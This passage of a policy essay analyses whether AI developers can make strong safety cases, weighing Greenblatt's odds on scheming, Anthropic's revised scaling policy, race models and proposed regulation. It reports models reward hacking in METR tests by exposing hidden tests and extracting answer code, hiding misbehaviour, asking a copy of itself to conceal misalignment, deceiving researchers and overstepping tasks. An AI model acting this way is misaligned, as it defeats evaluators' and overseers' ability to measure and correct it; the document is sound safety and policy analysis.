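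METR's experience with o3 that month fits the story. It evaluated the model in what it called "a relatively short time", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and used only simple scaffolds, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. It had the same problem in 2024, when it had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models. Small improvements to the scaffold raised performance a lot, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not say with confidence how capable the models might be.

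The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on showing that a model is unable to do great harm. If testers run out of time before they learn how to get the best performance from the model, they will underestimate what it can do, and the safety case will look stronger than it is.

METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. That was better than a few days, and about a quarter of the 113 days since o3's release. Four weeks of testing would also fit within the typical eight-week gap between Anthropic releases. The timescale argument does not seem to rule out a four-week test period, or even an eight-week one.

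By 2026 METR had run into cheating by a model it was testing, a problem that extra weeks alone might not solve. OpenAI had given METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual guardrails, and access to the reasoning the model writes out before answering (its raw chain of thought). METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

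The result depended largely on how METR treated the cheating. Counting each cheating attempt as a failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

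METR could fix some of this with ordinary work, such as closing loopholes in the tasks and writing longer ones. But it would need to repeat that work whenever a more capable model found new loopholes, so its measuring tools also have to keep up with the models.

METR's broader exercises on how a developer assesses risk inside the company take longer than a typical test of one model. One ran from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. Between 1 September and 7 October alone, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

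### What Greenblatt thinks a strong case would take

All of these windows are for tests that developers already run, and passing them would fall far short of a high-assurance safety case. Greenblatt's January 2025 essay gives the most explicit estimate of whether a company could make one. If, within four years, a company builds and uses AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task a person could do remotely, he gives frontier companies less than a 20% chance of succeeding at high-assurance safety cases.

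The figure is Greenblatt's personal judgement, but he explains his reasoning. One obstacle is security, since anyone who stole the model could use it without safeguards. He thinks a high-assurance case would very likely require protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He expects no company to achieve that within four years, particularly without severely reducing its productivity.

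The other main obstacle is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt describes a favourable case in which the model's design makes scheming less likely, experiments on deliberately misaligned models are encouraging, and the model behaves well in tests. He gives this case around a 15% chance. Even then, he could imagine lowering his probability of scheming only to about 3%, whereas his target for total existential risk is 0.25%.

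The distance between those two numbers is easiest to see in odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and new evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which depends on how much likelier that evidence is if the event is true than if it is false. Here:

$$\frac{0.03}{0.97} \approx 0.0309, \qquad \frac{0.0025}{0.9975} \approx 0.0025, \qquad \frac{0.0309}{0.0025} \approx 12$$

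The developer therefore needs further evidence that is about 12 times likelier if the model is safe than if it is scheming. (Greenblatt says 13, which makes no practical difference.) How demanding this is depends heavily on the starting point and the target:

| Chance of scheming before the new evidence | To reach 5% | To reach 1% | To reach 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 5 times | about 25 times | about 100 times |
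| 3% | already there | about 3 times | about 12 times |

Greenblatt uses 20% only as an example of a fairly optimistic view that falls well short of high assurance. He has some sympathy for a 1% target, and thinks safety cases for a 5% risk would be more feasible, although they would probably need the same extreme security. He expects other well-regarded experts to start from similar beliefs. Someone four times as optimistic would start at 0.75% instead of 3%, and would still need evidence that is about three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe.

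The calculation is too strict in assuming that every scheming model would cause a catastrophe. If only half of them would, the developer would need a factor of about six. But it is too lenient in allotting the whole 0.25% to scheming, since Greenblatt intended that figure to also cover theft, misuse and everything else over the life of the company.

A single test would provide a factor of 12 if safe models always passed it and scheming models passed one time in 12. Two independent tests would be enough if safe models always passed both and scheming models passed each two times in seven. The difficulty is making the tests independent. Random hardware faults occur whether or not engineers are looking for them, so each extra hour of running adds evidence. But a scheming model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the next thousand of the same kind and pass them all. If safe and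 scheming models both pass nearly every time, the factor stays close to 1 however long the developer keeps testing.

Greenblatt considers whether AI itself could speed up the work. He optimistically supposes that developers get one year of AI systems that triple the pace of research and one year of systems that multiply it by ten, with half the benefit lost to practical problems. That would add about six years of research to the four calendar years. But about five of those six years would come from the tenfold systems, and the developer would first need good reason to believe those systems would not sabotage the safety research.

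### Who else doubts that such cases are coming soon

Karnofsky warned that security against state-backed thieves could require a pause of years. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would, within two years, reach the capability levels that called for such security. The only alternative to a pause that Karnofsky could see was to restrict use of the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. He cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that its highest level of security was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

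He also gives an example of a question that proved hard to settle even with a good method. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, after significant effort that included a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had neither compelling evidence that the risk was high nor a good enough case that it was low. It launched at least six models in that time.

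An informal survey of people who work on safety cases concluded that comprehensive cases for catastrophic risks were unlikely for at least four years. It supports Greenblatt less than it seems to, because only two researchers appear to have answered by email and much of its other evidence came from published work, including Greenblatt's own essay.

One of the two, the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, is more optimistic than the survey's headline suggests. He thinks companies could already provide high assurance against people misusing today's models to make weapons, and points out that red-teamers had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's safeguards. For extinction-level threats from AI far more capable than people, he does not expect high assurance for at least five years. But he thinks a couple of years of careful research might make developers more than 95% confident that such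 a system is safe. They would start with a model they trusted on a limited range of tasks, use it to help develop and check a slightly more capable one, and repeat the process.

Clymer's two statements are compatible because 95% confidence leaves a 5% risk, which is 20 times Greenblatt's target. Much of the disagreement about whether a "strong" safety case is possible comes from people having different risk levels in mind.

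### What has happened since the forecasts

Greenblatt's four-year period ends in January 2029, and almost half of it has passed. His starting assumption, that AI might surpass top experts in that time, looks more plausible than it did. Axios reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has already reached artificial general intelligence, although Greenblatt's threshold is higher than most definitions of that term require. No company has yet published a high-assurance safety case for a frontier model.

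Developers have made weaker claims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* calls GPT-6 Astra the most aligned model in the world, meaning roughly that it does what its users and developers intend better than any other model. This claim only compares the model with others, so it could be true of a model that is still much too dangerous to meet Greenblatt's target. Around the same time, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

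The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol shows both progress and its limits. METR and OpenAI found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI's records included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was still somewhat reassured because OpenAI had caught this behaviour and shared what it found. It credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions.

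METR added that it might become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This is an example of Greenblatt's problem, because a clean result is weak evidence of safety if a model that has learned to hide is about as likely to produce one as a safe model. METR thinks traditional pre-release tests can't settle the matter, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

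METR has since proposed ways of using that access, such as studying a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training could have suppressed signs of worse misalignment. This is work on the missing methods, but it has not yet produced anything like a reliable factor of 12.

### Lack of time and lack of method

A developer may be unable to make a safety case because it has not done the work, or because nobody knows what work would suffice. In the first case, the developer or its testers know the method, and extra weeks or staff produce better evidence, at least up to a point. For example, METR could have learned more about o3 with another month and better scaffolds, and more red-teaming will find more weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. OpenAI's reported cuts in 2025 reduced this kind of evidence.

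Ruling out scheming to Greenblatt's standard, by contrast, would require a better method, and nobody can schedule its invention. A developer that waited 16 weeks between models instead of eight could run twice as many behavioural tests but learn little more about whether the model was only pretending to behave. Security against state attackers falls somewhere in between, because engineers know many of the necessary measures, but some would take years to build, and RAND does not think a company could complete them alone.

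The best support for the timescale argument, from Greenblatt and Karnofsky, is mostly that developers lack the methods to make a strong safety case, rather than the time. The pace of releases is therefore less important than it first appears. A developer that released one model per decade still could not certify its first one to a 0.25% standard if it had no way to detect scheming.

Calendar time still matters because researchers need it to invent the methods. Greenblatt's estimate is explicitly for a world where very powerful AI arrives within four years, and he would presumably be more hopeful if it took twenty. A longer wait before the most dangerous models exist anywhere would help in that case, which is different from a longer gap between one company's releases.

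The argument is therefore strongest against requiring a developer to prove very low risk before it continues, and weakest against requirements that take a few weeks and use existing methods. If a company refused to give testers a second month with a new model, arguing that high assurance would take years, it would be using the difficulty of detecting scheming as an excuse to skip tests that METR already knows how to run.

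## If one careful developer slowed down alone, would the risk rise?

A developer could probably spend a few extra weeks on testing and stay at the frontier, but it would probably fall behind if it paused for years. The displacement argument is that less careful developers could then take over, leaving the world in more danger than if the careful one had kept going. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy on the assumption that this could happen.

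### From an escape clause to a new policy

AI companies included the argument in their policies as an exception with strict conditions. In 2023 METR was promoting responsible scaling policies, the first frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer promises to stop building more capable models if its protections fall behind. METR acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that such promises could increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones went as fast as they could.

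METR's remedy was to let a developer continue if it believed that its rivals' work posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to keep pressing for limits on every developer, itself included. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe, so using the displacement argument would mean admitting to an immediate risk of catastrophe.

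By January 2025, Greenblatt was treating a situation METR had treated as an emergency as the normal case. He thought that if powerful AI arrived soon, a notably responsible company should usually keep going even without high assurance. He noted that some people admired Anthropic because they expected it to pause, and wrote that he would think less of the company's judgement if he expected the same.

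Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped any promise to pause alone. The company's old policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It describes catastrophic risk as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers took precautions but one developer's precautions may achieve little or backfire. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others carry on without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen, but it changed the policy because it thought that situation likely enough to prepare for.

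Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to ambiguous evidence of danger, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. It chose not to define those safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, because it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

In the same announcement, Anthropic says it introduced its May 2025 protections against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost. Its experience therefore doesn't support a general claim that a developer can't afford safety measures its rivals lack. Anthropic's argument is about measures much harder than any it has yet taken.

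### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists are nearly the same for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry continuously.

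Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plan for itself differ for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, not even the most capable states or the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of the danger its models pose. Anthropic can promise to do all of this, but none of it commits the company to reaching a particular level of safety.

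Some promises depend on competitors. In an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company commits itself in three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
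- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

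"Highly capable" is a demanding condition, met, for example, by a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Neither promise to delay covers the situation central to the displacement argument, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Karnofsky sees the appendix mainly as a signal of the company's intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both small.

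In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other situations, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It has kept the option of pausing alone, but outsiders have no rule for predicting when it would do so.

### Why Karnofsky opposes promising to pause

Karnofsky's main reason is that evidence can fall in a "grey zone", where a developer can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. The original hope was that a developer whose model reached a dangerous capability would stop and use its evidence to persuade others to stop too. But suppose the evidence leaves a fair-minded reader thinking there is a 20% chance that a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. That is far too high for the developer to call the model safe, but probably too low to persuade a rival or a government to halt development.

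Anthropic's evidence on biological weapons risk remained ambiguous even after a long laboratory trial, partly, the company says, because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this grey zone. He thinks a company that paused there would look deluded, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire.

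An aircraft maker in the same position would not get its certificate, because the regulator does not have to prove that a design is dangerous. The grey zone makes pausing futile only if the people a developer needs to convince will not act until someone has demonstrated danger. Karnofsky thinks this is true of today's politics, and he may be right, but the politics could change.

He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, since a company that has fallen behind has an obvious motive to want everyone to stop. He rejects the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better if both held back but is tempted to cheat. He says some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, but that would also be true in a prisoner's dilemma. A negotiated slowdown depends more on whether those companies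 would stop if everyone else did, which outsiders cannot easily judge because he does not name them.

Another of Karnofsky's reasons has little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models had not crossed them. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions. Still, it is a good reason to worry about a company that assesses itself under a rule that could ruin it. That worry could justify weakening the rule, as Anthropic did, but it could equally justify letting someone else make the assessment.

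### How rivals' frameworks handle the problem

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section on marginal risk, meaning the risk one developer adds to what others already impose. This section allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in an area if the company can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026 OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

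Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommended its safeguards for the whole industry, said they would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether the others did.

OpenAI starts from a fixed standard and reserves the right to lower it after a rival has acted. Anthropic sets no fixed standard at the outset for the most capable models, but offers to raise its own if its rivals prove careful or fall far behind. Google DeepMind states its condition in general terms, without a list of tests like OpenAI's. OpenAI's approach fits the displacement argument best of the three, because a developer can't lower its standard merely by predicting that somebody else will be careless.

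Even so, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after the company introduced it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. One weakness is that being "more protective" than the other developer could require very little, since that developer may have hardly any safeguards. Another is that small increases in risk add up. If five developers in turn each decided that adding 5% to the existing risk was not meaningful, the total would rise by about 28%.

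Anthropic has a procedural check instead. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other developers, it must explain how they compare, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers.

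That promise addresses a moral problem that marginal reasoning can hide. Greenblatt illustrates it with three people who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Each commits murder, even though the victim would have died without that person's shot. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe is imposing a 5% risk, even if another company's AI would have caused the same catastrophe. The displacement argument concerns only the change in total risk, so someone who thinks a company must not impose such dangers at all could accept all its premises and still reject its conclusion.

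### Putting numbers on the trade-off

For anyone who does care about total risk, the answer depends on numbers that supporters of the argument rarely give. Suppose that either a careful developer or a careless one will be in the lead when AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. Let $q$ be the chance that the careful one leads, $c$ the risk of catastrophe if it does, and $k$ the risk if the careless one does. The total risk is:

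$$R = qc + (1-q)k$$

With invented values of $q = 0.5$, $c = 5\%$ and $k = 10\%$, the total risk is 7.5%. If the careful developer adopts heavyweight assurance and cuts $c$ to 1%, but its chance of leading falls to 0.2, the total rises to 8.2%. The displacement argument is correct in this case, because the careful developer's contribution falls by 2.3 percentage points, from 2.5 to 0.2, while the careless developer's rises by 3, from 5 to 8.

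If the careful developer had started with a risk of 8%, however, the total would have been 9%, and the same assurance with the same loss of position would have reduced it to 8.2%. The formula is easier to interpret after some rearrangement:

$$R = k - q(k-c)$$

The careful developer reduces total risk by its chance of leading times its safety advantage over the rival. Slowing down lowers total risk further if the advantage grows by a larger factor than the chance of leading shrinks. In the first example, the advantage grows from 5 points to 9, so slowing down lowers the risk as long as $q$ stays above $0.5 \times 5/9$, or about 0.28.

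| Careful developer's risk before assurance | Total risk before | Total risk after, if $q$ falls to 0.2 | Slowing pays if $q$ stays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 0.28 |
| 8% | 9.0% | 8.2% | 0.11 |
| 10% (same as the rival) | 10.0% | 8.2% | 0 |

The argument is strongest for a developer that is already much safer than its rival and has little left to gain from assurance, and it fails completely if the developer is no safer than its rival. A company that uses the argument therefore has to show that its own $c$ is already low, but heavyweight assurance is meant to produce that kind of evidence.

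The formula leaves open how much a given delay reduces $q$. One way to get a feel for this is to assume that the two developers are level on average, and that the gap between the dates on which they would reach dangerous AI is random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months. The careful developer's chance of being first then falls with delay as follows:

| Delay from assurance | Chance of leading | Total risk if assurance cuts $c$ to 1% |
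|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.43 | 6.1% |
| 3 months | 0.31 | 7.2% |
| 6 months | 0.16 | 8.6% |
| 12 months | 0.02 | 9.8% |

The risk without slowing down is 7.5%, so the break-even delay is about three and a half months. The six-month standard deviation is as invented as the other numbers, and with a standard deviation of a year the break-even delay would be about seven months. The table also generously assumes that a one-month delay reduces the careful developer's risk as much as a twelve-month one. But a one-month delay would be worthwhile with a much smaller reduction, from 5% to anything below about 4.2%.

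On these assumptions, a lone developer would make the world more dangerous by spending five years on certification, but would probably make it safer by spending another month on useful tests. People call both "slowing down", which may be why each side of the debate finds its own view obvious.

### What the model omits

The calculation treats $k$, the danger if the careless developer leads, as fixed. In fact $k$ varies, and fairly small changes in it can reverse the result.

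A careful developer that falls behind may be less able to do safety research that everyone can use, as Anthropic fears. It may also be less able to use its own powerful AI against threats from other projects, as Greenblatt hopes a careful developer would. If these losses raised $k$ from 10% to 11% in the example where $q$ falls to 0.2, total risk would be 9% instead of 8.2%. But a developer that slowed down to do more safety research might publish methods that its rivals could use, or shame them into doing better. If this reduced $k$ to just below 9.1%, slowing down would lower total risk.

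There is some evidence that rivals follow an example. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. Anthropic also thinks the frameworks informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. But its rivals copied documents and fairly affordable safeguards. Nobody has tested whether they would copy a long pause, and Karnofsky expects some to do the opposite.

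The model also omits how the careful developer's pace affects the rival's. A careful developer that stays at the frontier shows others what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. If it slowed down, the rival might slow down a little too, which would give researchers more time to invent the missing methods for detecting scheming. Or the rival might speed up to take advantage. Whether developers are in such an arms race is disputed.

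Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which rivals do react. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety. The model also includes "enmity", $e$, which measures how much a team would mind another team succeeding. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and at 1 it regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a disaster.

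Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can win only by choosing a level below $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets a safe outcome with probability $s$ but values that outcome at only $1-e$. It will therefore cut its safety far enough to win whenever:

$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

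So the leader can take precautions up to $\Delta/e$ without tempting the other team to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, its safety level can reach 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles that safety level to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

Armstrong and his co-authors find that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also find, to their surprise, that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own.

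This supports part of Anthropic's appendix, since a developer with a large lead can spend some of it on safety, as Anthropic promises to do. The result on information is harder to reconcile with the appendix, because Anthropic's promise to delay when ahead depends on knowing how far along its competitors are. The model also does not show that a careful developer ought to stay in front, because its teams differ in skill but would all cut corners in the same position. Finally, it assumes that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit, whereas Anthropic introduced its weapons safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost.

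### Who gets to be the careful developer?

Any company can claim to be the careful one, so the displacement argument could persuade every developer at once. Greenblatt grants that less responsible companies will probably reason as he does. He also expects a company's leaders to be more optimistic than he is about how responsibly they will run it.

Two developers might each put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 10%, in which case at least one must be wrong. In the example where assurance reduces the chance of leading from 0.5 to 0.2, both would refuse to adopt it, although total risk would fall to 1% if both did. Both could be sincere, and we can't use the argument to tell a developer that is right from one that overrates itself.

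One reply is that outsiders can compare developers. Anthropic came first when Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks, so it has a better claim than most to be the careful developer. But it earned only about a third of the available marks, and that was before it removed the pause. The scoring assessed written commitments rather than actual risk. A ranking also doesn't show how large the gap between $c$ and $k$ is, which decides whether the argument works, so being the most careful of several careless developers would not be enough.

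Developers also disclose little about the lead they would lose. Anthropic justified the 2026 change without estimating how far behind a pause of a given length would put it, or how much that would raise the danger. But its new rules require it to set out what it knows about competitors when it relies on this argument. To produce a useful estimate, a company would need to name the rivals likely to benefit, compare their safeguards, and state how long a delay it could accept. Some of this would be commercially sensitive, but the company could show it to outside reviewers in confidence.

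### Did Anthropic break its word?

Many people had understood Anthropic to have made a firm commitment, and with reason. In 2024 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Nick Joseph, its head of training, said in an interview that the company should pause if it could not deal with the dangers.

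Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions explicitly said it might relax safeguards if other developers went ahead without them. Greenblatt pointed out that provision a year before the change and concluded that Anthropic had not clearly committed to high-assurance safety cases. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He thinks it was better to correct it early than to drop the promise once keeping it began to hurt the company, because he doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy.

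This did not satisfy the critics. One reader of Karnofsky's explanation had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but was sadder to see what the reader considered Karnofsky shirking responsibility over government regulation. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. Both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development signed the statement, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

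The signatures don't show that a lone pause would make the world safer, and many signatories may have had other complaints. But losing trust does practical harm even if the displacement argument is right. Anthropic hopes that developers will match each other's precautions if each can demonstrate its own. That requires rivals to believe what Anthropic says it will do, and they have now seen it withdraw a commitment that many people had relied on. How much damage this did depends on how credible the commitment was, since a promise nobody expects a company to keep has little value, and that credibility is hard to know.

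### What two delays cost OpenAI

OpenAI slowed down twice in the second half of 2026, which gives some evidence of what a developer loses by a short delay. In July, its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and others. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The company had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

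OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the precautions. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and many research tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Yet OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. The decision to take the precautions was not purely a matter of conscience, since, as TechSpot noted, it came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down.

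The second delay stopped a release altogether. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). People expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. But in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

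OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers waited at most two months past the planned launch for a better model, and possibly only a few weeks. In the meantime, they could use GPT-6 Astra, as well as the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models that OpenAI had launched the week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra came 59 to 88 days after GPT-6 Astra, which is not an unusual gap for OpenAI even when nothing goes wrong.

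Meanwhile, Anthropic released several models in September and early October, and Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November. Some customers may have switched to these rivals, and OpenAI has not said what the cancelled model cost to train or how much revenue it lost. OpenAI may also have been working on GPT-6.2 Astra already at the time of the cancellation, which would then have delayed its progress by less than the dates suggest. Still, a leading developer cancelled a flagship model on safety grounds even though no rule obliged its competitors to do the same, and it had a better one on sale within about two months.

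In the model with a six-month standard deviation, a two-month delay would reduce a developer's chance of leading from 0.5 to about 0.37. To justify that, the delay would have to cut a 5% risk to about 3.2%. That seems possible if the tests find a serious fault, as OpenAI's were meant to, and the developer corrects it, but nobody has measured the reduction. The two delays are much weaker evidence about a pause of years, when OpenAI would have had to forgo GPT-6.2 Astra and its successors as well.

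OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that a company can hold back alone while wanting every other developer to do the same. Earlier in September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A binding rule for all developers would remove much of the competitive disadvantage that makes a long pause unattractive to any one of them.

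## Does the argument survive a rule that binds every developer?

The displacement argument is about a developer that slows down alone. If a law makes every developer do the same safety work, a careful company loses no ground to a careless one by doing it, so premise 4 fails among the companies the law covers. The timescale argument still applies, because if heavyweight certification takes years, a law requiring it would delay every covered developer that long, and a developer the law doesn't cover might overtake them in that time.

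Developers can't easily arrange a common rule among themselves. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and any of them could leave the agreement when it became inconvenient. Even Anthropic, which thinks third parties should probably govern the whole industry, can't make that happen alone. The main American proposals therefore rely on legislation, but they differ on whether developers should have to wait for permission.

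### Approval before training and before release

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's process for certifying aircraft types, with some features from how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The regulator would approve the model itself, not the products that other businesses build with it. A developer would need permission before training, and again before releasing, any model that takes more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train.

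To start training, the developer would submit the model's design, a training timetable, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It would also predict how capable the model will be at set points during training. If the model's results fell outside the agreed range, the developer would have to revise its later predictions, and perhaps tighten its security. If the model already equalled the best in the world a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further, the regulator could halt the training.

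Salvador expects training to take several months. During that time the developer and the regulator would write a "certification basis", the list of requirements the model must meet before release, and plan experiments to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. If the regulator approved the model, it would specify how the developer may deploy the model and which safeguards the developer must maintain afterwards.

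Aviation's requirements are very specific. For example, once a twin-engine airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% for the rest of the take-off path. Nobody can yet write such a specific requirement about scheming. Salvador doesn't attempt a full list of requirements and calls showing compliance a "deep challenge". A regulator would therefore have no better methods than a company acting alone. It could refuse every sufficiently powerful model until researchers found better tests, which would amount to a ban. Or it could require only what existing tests can show, but its certificate would then give much less assurance than an aircraft's.

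The timetable is also a problem. Salvador assumed a new generation of models every one to two years. That still roughly fits OpenAI, which took 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but not Anthropic, which releases a flagship every eight weeks. Because leads in the industry never last longer than a year, Salvador thinks the acceptable delay may be quite small. Regulators get faster with practice. The FDA's median review of a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 in 2022, even though it was approving many more drugs by then. But the clinical trials that supply the evidence can still take up to a decade.

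### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, gives developers more duties as they grow but doesn't make them wait for approval of any model. Each tier in the table also has the duties of the tiers above it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
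| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Register with the government; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body licensed by the government, to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

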